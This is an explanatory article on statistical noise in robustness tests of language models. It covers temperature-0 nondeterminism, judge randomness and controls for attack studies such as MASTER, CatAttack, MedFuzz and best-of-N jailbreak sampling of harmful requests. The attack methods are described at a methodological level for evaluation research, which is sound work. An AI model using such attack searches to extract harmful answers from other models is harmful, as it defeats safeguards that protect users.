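Answers can still vary at a temperature of 0, mainly because the size of a server's batches changes with traffic. The arithmetic for a given batch can be repeatable, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, but the user can't control which batch a request joins. Thinking Machines ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. After it changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the arithmetic, all 1,000 responses were identical.

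*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025; since retitled *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*) gives a small example of how the order of additions can change a total. The example adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. Just above 1, the numbers BF16 can represent are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a sum that rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also gives 1. The more precise 32-bit format, FP32, gives the same result in both orders.

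A difference this small matters only when two tokens are almost tied. In one case, Yuan and colleagues examined two runs of the same prompt that diverged at a choice between "know" and "have". In one run, the probability of "know" was 49.75% and that of "have" was 43.91%. In the other, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%, so the model continued with a different word. Such near-ties are common in reasoning models.

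To measure the effect on scores, the researchers ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of chip, two chip counts and three batch sizes. Accuracy varied most for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek on the 2024 AIME problems. In BF16, its standard deviation across the set-ups was 9 percentage points, or about three of the test's 30 problems. On a set of 500 maths problems, the standard deviation was 1 point. With FP32, the variation nearly disappeared on both sets.

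A tester who keeps the same settings throughout should see less variation. Faghih and colleagues ran four models twice with identical settings, at temperature 0, on 6,596 wordings of school maths questions. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of results changed, about equally often from right to wrong and from wrong to right. At that rate, a test of 200 items would produce only one or two robust-only successes. This is a useful baseline for recent studies at temperature 0, although the questions were fairly easy and the models rather small.

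Results can change more on less certain tasks. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), an audit of mental health patients simulated by language models, drew 30 responses per prompt from four models. Patients' categories changed at a rate of 31.7% with default settings and 13.1% at temperature 0, though the setting made no detectable difference for one model, GLM-4.7. The cases that stayed unstable at temperature 0 were close to the boundary for treatment. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, similarly describes the remaining variation as limited to items on which the model is almost evenly split between two options. A mild attack is also most likely to change the result on these items.

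Wording can vary much more than correctness. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 ordinary prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature 0. Responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. Two differently worded answers may both be right, so these figures do not measure how often a success became a failure, but they do mean that the judge often receives a different text when a prompt is repeated.

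Developers can remove the differences caused by batching. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested three small models at temperature 0 under different batch conditions. He then reran 55 cases in which the recorded result had changed with the batch. The change recurred in 22 of them with standard software and in none with a setting that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) treats exact reproducibility as an engineering problem that developers can solve with some loss of speed. But someone testing a commercial model over the internet has to accept whatever the provider runs.

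### Randomness in the judge

A paired test records the judge's verdicts, so any inconsistency in the judge looks like inconsistency in the model. Suppose a model answers all 200 items correctly in both conditions, and the judge wrongly rejects 3% of correct answers at random. The expected number of robust-only successes is then 200 × 0.97 × 0.03, or about six. The judge's errors alone can therefore produce more contradictions than the 200-item example contains.

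This happened in Kadadekar's study, where an automatic scorer flagged possible changes in whether a model refused a request. Kadadekar checked 63 of them by hand and found that only 17 were genuine. The other 73% were scoring errors, for instance when the model refused both times but phrased the refusal differently. Correcting for these errors reduced the estimated rate of change to about 0.16% of all cases. Kadadekar was the only reviewer, so the exact number is uncertain.

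Language models that act as judges also add randomness. Monteuuis and colleagues measured it for harmful requests, where "success" means obtaining a harmful answer. They used four attacks, five target models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and two judges from Meta's Llama Guard family. Normally, one harmful verdict counts as a success for the attack. They also tried a stricter rule that required ten harmful verdicts in a row from the judge.

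Requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered attack success by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations tested. When the judge's temperature was set to 0, attack success was the same with ten verdicts as with one. With ten verdicts required, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered attack success by at least 15 points, and in the most extreme case it fell from 86% to 32%.

The paper describes only ten prompts, though its appendix on confidence intervals gives the number as 1,000. With ten prompts, one changed result moves a run's score by 10 points. The target models were small or old, and all had downloadable weights. The exact effect sizes may not carry over to other models or judges.

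The flat line at a judge temperature of 0 is nearly guaranteed if the judge sees the same response each time, because a judge without randomness must repeat its verdict. The flat line still means that the target model did not cause the decline. Someone who saw only the falling success rate could easily have mistaken the judge's randomness for the model's and concluded that the model resisted on some attempts and gave in on others.

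Monteuuis and colleagues describe the usual single verdict as biased upwards. Whether it is depends on what the score should measure. A response that the judge rates as harmful 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of receiving ten harmful verdicts in a row (0.9¹⁰), so the ten-verdict rule rejects many responses that the judge nearly always rates as harmful. A single verdict is noisy, but the average of single verdicts accurately estimates how often the judge returns a harmful verdict. In a paired test, taking the majority of several verdicts would reduce the noise without making the standard so much stricter.

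Setting a judge's temperature to 0 makes its verdicts more consistent but not more accurate. If it misreads a certain phrasing, it will misread that phrasing every time. The tested model may use that phrasing in only one condition, which creates a mismatch that repeating the verdicts won't remove.

### Prediction noise and data noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, a paper first posted in December 2025 and since revised, separates two reasons why a test score might have come out differently. Prediction noise arises because a model can give different answers to the same question. Data noise arises because the testers could have picked other, equally suitable questions, and some questions are harder than others. The two add up exactly:

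total variance = data variance + prediction variance

If each result is a success or a failure, and p is an item's probability of success, the prediction variance is the average of p(1 − p) and the data variance is the variance of p across items. If an attack does nothing, the expected share of robust-only successes equals the prediction variance. Measuring a model's prediction variance therefore also gives the rate of contradictions to expect from chance alone.

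Wang also found a rule of thumb for estimating prediction variance when nobody has measured it. Across many tests, a beta distribution, which can be bell- or U-shaped, fitted the spread of success probabilities well. For a model with accuracy N, the fitted distribution has a variance of N(1 − N)/2, which leaves the same amount for prediction variance. At an accuracy of 80%, a useless attack would therefore produce robust-only successes on 8% of items, half the rate expected if every item had p = 0.8. The direct measure would be 90%. The rule works less well for multiple-choice tests on which a model is close to guessing, and the split between the two kinds of variance changes with sampling temperature.

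Comparing two sets of results on the same questions cancels out much of the data noise, because a hard question is hard both times. Wang illustrates this with two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. The table gives the smallest difference in accuracy that would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. "Averaged" means that each model's accuracy is averaged over many answers to every question, which removes most of the prediction noise.

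| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, one answer each | 6 points | 11 points |
| Different questions, averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Same questions, one answer each | 4 points | 8 points |
| Same questions, averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Using the same questions or averaging the answers alone reduces the noise only moderately, but doing both reduces it by a factor of three to six. This is because prediction noise, which comes from random answers, usually exceeds data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, once the questions are the same. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. Models of similar ability tend to do poorly on the same questions, so little data noise remains in the difference between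 them.

Wang compared different models, whereas a test of the hypothesis compares one model with itself under two conditions. The same formulas apply, but the data noise should often be even smaller. If an attack has no effect, p − q is zero for every item, so the data noise is zero and only prediction noise remains. In the 200-item example, p − q is 0.3 on 40 items and zero on the rest, which gives a data variance of 0.0144 for the difference. The prediction variance is 0.09, about 86% of the total. With one run per condition, the 6-point gap has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Averaging away all the prediction noise would reduce the standard error to 0.85 points.

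These results come from tests with clear right answers, and there are exceptions. On CRUXEval, which tests whether models understand short programs, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2. The total noise hardly changed, because the lower temperature made the answers to each question more consistent but increased the differences between questions.

### Why a fixed seed or temperature 0 doesn't solve the problem

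A seed is the number that starts a random number generator. A tester who fixes it may get exactly the same table every time, but this doesn't show that the result is stable, because each run repeats the same draw. With another seed, different items would contradict the hypothesis, though their expected share would still be the average of q(1 − p). Using one seed for both conditions doesn't make the runs comparable either, because the attack changes the token probabilities and the same random numbers can then select different words.

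A seed also controls only the sampling, and *The Token Not Taken* points out that it has no effect on the rounding differences that come from batching. Wang calls both a fixed seed and a low temperature "brittle" because they work only for exactly the same model. After a small update to the model, the tester would have a new arbitrary draw.

A temperature of 0 changes what the test measures. Suppose a model starts a problem with method A 40% of the time and with methods B and C 30% of the time each. Method A always leads to a wrong answer, and the other two always lead to the right one. The model succeeds 60% of the time when it samples at these rates, but at temperature 0 it always chooses method A and never solves the problem. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* found a related effect in practice, where the answer at temperature 0 was not the centre of the answers at default settings.

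In the 200-item example, the model at temperature 0 would either always or never solve each of the 40 uncertain items in each condition. Suppose it solves 24 of them in plain form and 12 under attack, matching the original chances, and the two sets are unrelated. The expected number of robust-only successes is still 40 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 4.8. But now the same items would contradict the hypothesis on every repetition, and the tester might take this as proof that the attack helps on them. Whether the sets are unrelated will vary between models and attacks. If a model fails the same items in both conditions, there will be fewer contradictions.

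Work on harmless rewordings suggests that results at temperature 0 depend substantially on accidents of phrasing. Faghih and colleagues compared the result for each question's original wording with the result for most of its rewordings. For the median model, the two were opposite on 15.3% of questions in TruthfulQA, 11.3% in MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), and 3.4% in the easier GSM8K. These reversals included both successes on questions that the model usually fails and failures on questions that it usually solves. An attacked version is also a rewording, so part of any mismatch may be unrelated to the attack's intended effect.

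To deal with the randomness, Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several answers at a temperature above 0 and reporting the average with error bars. If a single run at temperature 0 is unavoidable, they recommend using FP32. For the hypothesis, each item's results matter as well as the average. If a model solves the plain version of an item in six runs out of ten and the attacked version in three, these results give rough estimates of p and q, and a single robust-only success among those runs is unsurprising.

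## How attack procedures bias the comparison, and the controls that correct it

Many attack studies test the plain and attacked versions of an item differently. The model gets one try at the plain version. If it succeeds, the attack begins and continues until the model fails or the attack budget runs out. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses but a poor way to test the hypothesis. Items the model fails in plain form are never attacked, so robust-only successes cannot be observed, and chance failures can look like an effect of the attack.

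### Attacking only solved items

Researchers often skip the items a model has failed because an attack can't lower the score on a question the model already gets wrong. Rajeev and colleagues dropped such questions before searching for misleading sentences. In *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) attacked only maths problems the model had solved. Ness, Matton and colleagues (2024) did the same with medical exam questions in *MedFuzz*. None of these attacks could have produced a robust-only success, since that requires attacking an item the model has failed.

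In the 200-item example, selecting items by a single plain run would keep 164 and drop 36. The dropped items are the 20 that the model never solves and 16 of the 40 uncertain ones, which it happened to fail on that run. Under attack, it would solve about five of those 16 (16 × 0.3 = 4.8). These five are the only robust-only successes in the example, and a study that attacks only solved items would miss them all. It would report a robust accuracy of 73.5% instead of 76%, and its direct measure would be 100% whatever the model did.

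This selection also exaggerates the damage from an attack. The 164 selected items include 24 uncertain ones, which the model fails 40% of the time without an attack. A second run of the 164 without an attack would therefore produce about ten failures, compared with 17 under attack. More than half of the failures attributed to the attack would be expected without it. This is regression to the mean, in which a group chosen for its good results on a noisy test tends to do worse the next time.

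Leaving robust-only successes out of a metric does less harm than never collecting them. The flip rate in *Fragile Reasoning* excludes changes from wrong to right, but the model attempted both versions of every problem, so anyone with the raw results could still count those changes.

### How the attack budget creates failures

An attack that stops at the first failure succeeds if the model fails on any one attempt. If the model solves an item with probability p on each of k independent runs, it fails at least once with probability 1 − p^k. The table shows this probability for repeated runs of the same item with no attack.

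| Success probability per run | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 14% |
| 95% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 54% |
| 80% | 20% | 49% | 67% | 96% |

The size of the effect depends on how the failures are distributed across items. If a model always solves 95% of the items and never solves the rest, repeated runs don't lower its score. A model that has a 95% chance of solving each item on any run has the same single-run accuracy, but it solves only 46% of the items in all of 15 runs.

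A large budget also makes the hypothesis look truer than it is. Suppose again that a model always solves half of the items and solves each of the others 60% of the time, and that the attack has no effect. With one run per condition, both accuracies are 80% and the direct measure is 85%. If an item counts as solved under attack only after 15 successes in a row, robust accuracy falls to 50% and the direct measure rises to almost 100%, because almost all the items that still count as solved are ones the model always solves, with or without the attack.

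The clearest measurements of the budget effect come from tests with harmful requests, where the attacker succeeds if the model gives a harmful answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published comparison in which one attack succeeded 89% of the time and a rival 31%. The first attack drew 392 responses per request and kept the one that looked most harmful, while the rival drew only one. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

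They then sent 160 unchanged requests, without any attack, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an old model from Meta, and drew 50 responses to each at a very high temperature of 2.0. At least one response was harmful for 83% of the requests. The requests came from a study of 17 attacks. The best of those attacks reached 88% on this model, also with about 50 attempts, and most of the others scored below 60%. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different judges.

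In a separate test, Chouldechova and colleagues also varied the temperature. The success rate of a single response stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily with temperature. This happened because more requests had a small chance of working at higher temperatures instead of almost none. The average success rate of single responses, whether success means a harmful answer or a correct one, therefore does not show how much the score will change when many responses are sampled.

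### Clean re-runs at an equal budget

A tester can measure the budget effect by running the unchanged item as many times as the attack runs its altered versions. Hou and colleagues did this for their attack, MASTER (Math Stress Tester). In MASTER, one language model rewrites a maths problem, and the target model answers the new version. Another model checks that the rewrite has kept the meaning and that the answer is wrong. The rewriter receives the verdict and tries again. Five of these exchanges run in parallel, each with up to three rewrites, so MASTER can try up to 15 rewrites of a problem. It stops as soon as one succeeds.

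One target was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, a small model trained on the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek R1. It solved 416 of the 500 problems in MATH-500 (83.2%), and MASTER found a failure for 261 of these. The remaining 155 give a robust accuracy of 31.0%. The 84 problems that the model failed in plain form count as failures under attack, although it was never tested on attacked versions of them.

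On GSM8K, an easier set of school maths problems, the researchers attacked a random 300 of the problems each model had solved. They then estimated robust accuracy as natural accuracy × (1 − failure rate), which holds only if there are no robust-only successes. By this estimate, the distilled model's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 31.9%. On MATH-500 they attacked every solved problem, so they didn't need to estimate, but attacking only solved problems leads to the same formula.

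The control is in an appendix and covers two of the models. The researchers ran each unchanged problem as many times as MASTER had run its rewrites and counted it as failed if any answer was wrong.

| Model | Problems | Failed in unchanged form | Failed under MASTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | MATH-500 | 42% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | GSM8K | 39% | 62% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | MATH-500 | 78% | 89% |
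| LLaMA-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 68% | 94% |

The MASTER attack caused more failures than repeating the unchanged problems in all four comparisons, but repetition alone produced between 64% and 88% as many. For the distilled model on MATH-500, the attack added about 21 percentage points to a failure rate that was already 42% without it. Hou and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that the attack, rather than repeated sampling, was the main cause of the failures.

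The effect of each rewrite may have been small. If all the problems were equally hard and each had 15 runs, an error rate of 3.6% per run would be enough to produce the 42%, and 6.4% would produce the 63%. Real problems differ in difficulty, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that a 52-point fall in accuracy can come from a few extra errors per hundred answers.

However, the control is flawed because the clean re-runs used a temperature of 0.6, while the figures for MASTER come from the main experiment, where the target model ran at 0. The unchanged problems would have produced far fewer failures at 0, and the attack might have produced more at 0.6. The difference of 21 points therefore mixes the effects of the attack and the temperature.

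Matching the budgets can also hide real damage. In the 200-item example, the attack halves the model's chance of success on the 40 uncertain items. Over 15 runs, the model will almost certainly fail each of those items at least once in either condition, so both accuracies would be 70% and the attack would seem to have no effect. Average success per run would show the drop, from 82% without the attack to 76% with it.

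MASTER's results on stronger models have no such control. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a large reasoning model from Alibaba, fell from 87% to 67% on the 2025 AIME problems, losing six of the 26 it had solved. If the model had a 2% chance of failing on each rewording, it would have failed at least once in 15 rewordings on about seven of those 26 problems.

Trying more rewrites exposes more failures. When the researchers raised the rewrite budget from 15 to 50 on GSM8K, the failure rate of LLaMA-3-8B rose from 64% to 88%. They also compared MASTER with GSM-Plus, the altered school maths questions by Li and colleagues. LLaMA-3.2-1B initially failed more often on MASTER than on GSM-Plus, at 94% against 79%. After they equalised the number of answers and ran GSM-Plus at a temperature of 0.6, GSM-Plus had the higher failure rate, at 97%. The temperature changed along with the budget, so the budget may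 not explain the whole reversal.

### A baseline with fewer chances

Rajeev and colleagues designed the final test of their attack, CatAttack, better than most. They found their misleading sentences by attacking problems that DeepSeek V3 had solved, but then added three of those sentences, unchanged, to 225 new problems without first removing the problems that the target models failed. Robust-only successes were therefore possible. However, there is a problem with the baseline for their headline result, which is that the sentences tripled DeepSeek R1's error rate from 1.5% to 4.5%.

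The 4.5% for attacked problems is a combined score that counts an error if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, so each problem had three chances to count as an error. The 1.5% for plain problems is an error rate per run, from ten runs of each problem. At that rate, three independent runs of a plain problem would include at least one error 4.4% of the time (1 − 0.985³).

The table compares this calculation with the reported results, assuming the paper numbers the sentences in its results in the order it introduces them.

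| | DeepSeek R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline error rate per run | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Advice to save 20% of earnings | 1.7 × baseline | 1.94 × baseline |
| Fact about cats | 1.0 × baseline | 1.24 × baseline |
| Question suggesting an answer of about 175 | 2.0 × baseline | 1.24 × baseline |
| Error with any of the three | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Expected from three plain tries | 4.4% | 8.2% |

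For both models, the combined error rate is almost exactly what three plain tries would give if every problem were equally likely to go wrong. The sentences could still have had an effect, because three plain tries would give an error rate below 4.4% if the errors all came from the same few hard problems.

The single-sentence results suggest that R1's errors tended to fall on the same problems. They imply error rates of about 2.6%, 1.5% and 3.0%. If the errors had been independent, the combined rate would have been 6.9%, well above the reported 4.5%. Errors on plain runs probably overlapped in the same way, so the fair ratio is likely more than 1 but well below 3.

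The single-sentence ratios are a better guide, since each compares one attempt with one attempt. They average about 1.6 for R1. But 1.5% of 225 problems is only three or four, so a few hard problems could account for much of the difference. The paper's abstract also reports that the fact about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but on this reading of the results it made no difference to R1 and raised the other model's error rate by about a quarter.

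The search that produced the sentences allowed more attempts and did not re-run the unmodified questions. With up to 20 attempts per question, an error rate of 2.2% per attempt would be enough to produce the attack's 35% success rate against DeepSeek V3.

These results come from the first version of the paper. According to Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, a later version covered more models, on 1,000 GSM8K problems, and error rates rose by as much as 700%.

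### Harmless edits of the same form

Clean re-runs show how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. An attack changes the prompt, and almost any change can alter the result. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested three model set-ups at a temperature of 0 and found that rewording a prompt can affect results far more than repeating it. When they repeated the same prompts, only 0.7% to 2.7% of the items ever changed result. When they reworded the prompts without changing the meaning, the typical spread of the paired differences was 11 to 58 times larger than with repetition. A tester who relied on clean re-runs at a temperature of 0 would therefore find almost no noise and attribute all other changes to the attack, including those that rewording alone could cause.

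The remedy is to give the model harmless edits that resemble the attack in form. Ness and colleagues developed an early version of this control for MedFuzz, in which GPT-4 attacked multiple-choice questions from a medical licensing exam by adding patient details that might appeal to stereotypes but should not change the diagnosis or treatment. After the target model answered, GPT-4 used the target's reasoning and stated confidence to plan the next attempt. Each attack ran for up to five rounds at a temperature of 1.0 and stopped at the first wrong answer. The researchers repeated the procedure five times for each of 1,181 questions.

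Accuracy fell more slowly with each extra round, and they suggest that it was converging on a new level. Repeated runs of unchanged questions would produce a similar curve, because the least certain items fail first. The overall results therefore cannot separate the attack from the budget. But the researchers also tested individual attacks for statistical significance, using what they call a permutation test. It works as follows:

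1. Estimate p₀, the probability that the model answers the original question correctly. This can come from the probabilities of the answer letters, averaged over several runs with the options in different orders, or from repeated sampling.
2. Estimate p_a, the same probability for the attacked question.
3. Calculate the size of the change, d = |p_a − p₀|.
4. Ask the attacking model for 30 control edits. Each replaces the details added by the attack with different ones, but keeps the sentence structure, the number of words and the right answer.
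5. For each control edit i, estimate the probability of a right answer, p_i, and calculate d_i = |p_i − p₀|.
6. The p-value is the share of the 30 control edits for which d_i is at least as large as d.

In one case, a six-year-old boy had jaundice, anaemia and bone pain. GPT-3.5 correctly chose sickle cell disease, but switched to another inherited blood condition, HbC, after the attack. The attack added details about a poor immigrant family who used herbal remedies and came from a region where HbC is common. One control edit instead described the parents as researchers in a region with malaria who believed in modern medicine.

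In one case, none of the 30 control edits changed the probability as much as the attack did, so the paper gives a p-value of less than 1/30. The main text lists four more values (0.1, 0.16, 0.5 and 0.63), although it describes only four cases in total. The appendix gives 0.1, 0.1666 and 0.1666 for the other three cases, and no case there has a value of 0.5 or 0.63. By either set of values, only one attack was clearly more damaging than ordinary edits of the same form.

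Even that result is weaker than it looks, because thirty control edits are too few for four cases. A common correction counts the attack itself as one of the edits, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/31, or about 3.2%. To allow for four tests, a researcher would usually require a p-value of 1.25% or less, which needs at least 79 control edits.

The attack also had an advantage over the controls because MedFuzz could try up to five versions and keep one that worked, while the model wrote each control edit without a search. If the attacks were no more harmful than the controls and MedFuzz kept the most damaging of five, it would still beat all 30 controls 5 times in 35, or 14% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because MedFuzz stops at the first wrong answer, but a fair control would use the same search to choose the harmless edits.

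Some details added to the boy's case were arguably medical evidence, such as a family history of thalassaemia, another inherited blood disorder. The researchers acknowledge that family and regional history made the wrong options more likely, though the blood test still pointed to sickle cell disease. The control edits could therefore have had less effect because they removed relevant facts, rather than because they removed stereotypes.

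A high p-value means that other details of the same length and structure affected the model about as much as the attack did, so the attack may still have been harmful. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers assume that the added information caused every change of answer, and they criticise the model's explanations for not mentioning it. Their own test supports that assumption in only one of the four cases.

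Testing the hypothesis also requires the sign of the difference, which the absolute value in d removes. Under the hypothesis, an attack can lower the probability of success but not raise it, so the test should distinguish edits that help the model from edits that hurt it.

A tester must also check that the control edits are harmless. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) describes a simple check using high school statistics questions. For each question, each of 26 models gave 30 answers to the original prompt and 30 to a version with added context. The differences in the number of right answers did not generally favor either version, although this can't prove that every edit was neutral. If a model solves a question 80% of the time in both versions, chance alone will typically produce a difference of about three right answers.

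The choice of harmless edit may not matter much. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found that different kinds of change, such as replacing spaces with tabs, had largely interchangeable effects. But an attack that adds several sentences still needs a control that adds a similar amount of text, because a change of spacing would not show how extra text affects the model.

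### Re-running a successful attack

When an attack stops at the first failure, that failure may be due to chance. Rerunning the same altered prompt gives an estimate of how often the model fails on it. Hou and colleagues ran every successful rewrite five more times, at a temperature of 0.6. The distilled DeepSeek model solved these rewrites 46% of the time on MATH-500 and 54% of the time on GSM8K. LLaMA-3.2-1B solved them 41% and 47% of the time, respectively.

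They describe the failures as reproducible weaknesses, and a failure rate of around half is certainly too high for isolated slips. But the robust accuracy of 31.0% counts each of these rewrites as a complete failure. If the distilled model had been credited with its average success rate on the 261 rewrites that succeeded as attacks, and had kept solving the other 155 problems, its robust accuracy on MATH-500 would have been about 55%. This figure is probably a little too high, because the model might also have failed some of those 155 at the higher temperature.

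The attack search picks out problems on which the model is already unreliable. The model might solve those problems only half the time even in plain form, so re-running only the attacked versions does not show that the attack caused the failures. The tester also has to re-run the plain versions of the same problems, as MedFuzz's permutation test does when it estimates both p₀ and p_a.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that several responses within one run of an attack are not repeated trials of the whole procedure. Ten more responses to one rewritten prompt measure the effect of that rewrite. To measure how reliably the attack finds equally damaging rewrites, researchers have to repeat the search.

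The three controls therefore answer different questions:

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clean re-runs at an equal budget | Failures that come from having more chances on the same prompt | Whether any change of wording would have done the same |
| Harmless edits of the same form | Failures that come from added length or new wording | Whether the attack won only because it had a longer search |
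| Re-runs of the successful attack | A single unlucky answer | Whether the model was just as unreliable on the plain item |

Hou and colleagues used clean re-runs and attack re-runs as controls, but no harmless rewrites. Harmless rewrites with the same budget as the attack would have been the most useful control, because the target model ran at a temperature of 0, where changing the wording matters much more than repeating the run.

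### A design that can test the hypothesis

To test the hypothesis, a study has to attack every item, including those that the model fails without an attack. If the attacker's search for a rewrite stops at the first wrong answer, an item that the model can't solve will usually get the first rewrite tried, while an item that the model solves will get one from a much longer search. The tester can avoid this by producing the same number of rewrites for every item and choosing one by a rule set in advance.

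The tester should then fix the attack and collect new answers to the chosen rewrite, discarding all those from the search. The search answers determined which rewrite won, so they make it look more damaging than it is. The simplest option is a fixed sentence, like those in CatAttack, because it needs no search on the test items. Another is to use rewrites that worked against a different model. When Hou and colleagues gave the distilled DeepSeek model the rewrites that had worked against LLaMA-3.2-1B, only 18% succeeded, compared with the 62% failure rate on GSM8K when MASTER attacked the model directly. The difference comes partly from losing the tailored search and partly from having one chance instead of 15.

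A search with many attempts can find answers that a particular judge misreads, so *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends scoring the final results with a different judge from the one used in the search, where possible. MASTER used the same judge for both, but when people checked 120 of its successful attacks by hand, they confirmed 117.

Finally, both conditions need the same number of new runs, with the same temperature and other settings. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends that, for harmful requests, testers ask the unchanged request five times if the attack is allowed five answers. It also recommends keeping the result for each request, which any test of the hypothesis requires. The run that first tested whether the model could solve an item should not count towards the score if it influenced the attack.

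For the 200-item example, a tester might choose one attacked version and one harmless edit of each item, then run these and the plain version ten times each, for a total of 6,000 answers. The average success rates would be close to the true 82% and 76%, and the harmless edits would show how much of the gap is due to new wording.

Each uncertain item has about a 5% chance of showing more successes under attack than in plain form, so about two of the 40 would seem to contradict the hypothesis by chance, even though it is true of all of them.

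## Statistical tests of the hypothesis

The hypothesis has three versions that are easy to confuse, and whether a few robust-only successes count against it depends on which version the tester means. As before, p is the probability of success on an item in the natural condition, and q is the probability in the adversarial condition.

| Claim | Meaning | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | No item is ever a robust-only success | One genuine robust-only success |
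| Item-level | On every item, q is at most p | Evidence that q exceeds p on at least one item |
| Average | Averaged over all items, q is at most p | Robust accuracy above natural accuracy by more than chance can explain |

If runs are independent, the strict claim can hold in every possible run only if each item has p = 1 or q = 0, because otherwise a robust-only success has probability q(1 − p), which is above zero. Either condition makes q at most p, so the strict claim implies the item-level claim, which implies the average claim. Neither implication holds in reverse. A single robust-only success refutes only the strict claim, but robust accuracy reliably higher than natural accuracy would refute all three.

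An average can hide effects on individual items. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, studied this problem for changes to websites and social programmes. If half of users click a button on the old version of a page and half click it on the new version, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have won over half of the users and put off the other half. Each user sees only one version, so the data can't show which happened. A language model can attempt both versions of an item, which helps, but one run of each gives only a random outcome, not the probabilities p and q.

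### Testing the strict claim

One robust-only success refutes the strict claim if the judge was right both times and the attack did not change which answer is correct. The strict claim is therefore easy to refute. In the 200-item example, a tester would find at least one such success in more than 99% of tests, even though the attack doesn't help on any of the items.

If no robust-only success appears among n items, the true rate r could still be above zero. The chance of seeing none is (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. With 200 items, the limit is 1.5%. The direct measure counts only the items solved under attack, so if there were 152 of these and none was a robust-only success, the tester could be 95% confident that the direct measure is at least 98%. Showing with the same confidence that robust-only successes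 occur on fewer than one item in a thousand would take about 3,000 items without a single one. All of these limits assume that the items are a random sample of the kind of item the tester cares about.

The usual formula for error bars fails here. It estimates the standard error of a rate r as √(r(1 − r)/n), which is zero when r is 0 or 1, so a test with no contradictions would seem to prove that there could never be any. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated 80,000 small datasets with known true values, and at 100 items the supposed 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Resampling the data (the bootstrap) did no better. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

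(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For the five robust-only successes among 200 items, the Wilson interval is 1.1% to 5.7%, while the usual normal approximation gives 0.3% to 4.7%. For the direct measure, 147/152, the Wilson interval is 92.5% to 98.6%.

### Testing the average claim

McNemar's test compares the two kinds of mismatch, b and c. If an attack makes no difference, a mismatch is equally likely to go either way, like a coin flip. The 200-item example has 22 mismatches, of which 17 are natural-only successes and 5 are robust-only. The p-value is the probability that 22 fair coin flips would split at least this unevenly:

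p-value = 2 × (sum of C(22, k) for k from 0 to 5) / 2²² = 2 × 35,443 / 4,194,304 ≈ 0.017

Here C(22, k) is the number of ways to choose k flips out of 22. The result is below the usual 5% threshold, so the attack probably lowers accuracy on average.

The other 178 items don't enter the calculation. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items, in which a new method fixes eight failures and breaks one success. The p-value is 0.039. It would be the same if those nine changes occurred among 20,000 items, but the accuracy gap would be 0.035 percentage points instead of 35. A tester should therefore report the accuracy gap along with the p-value.

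McNemar's test also does not need a clean re-run to account for random sampling. When p = q, chance mismatches are equally likely in both directions, so they make the test less sensitive but do not bias it.

A low p-value in this test is not evidence for the strict or the item-level claim, because the test only compares the number of robust-only successes (five) with the number of natural-only ones (17). A deterministic model could produce the same table, and so the same p-value, even though the item-level claim would be false. To refute the average claim in a one-sided test at the 5% level, at least 16 of the 22 mismatches would have to be robust-only successes.

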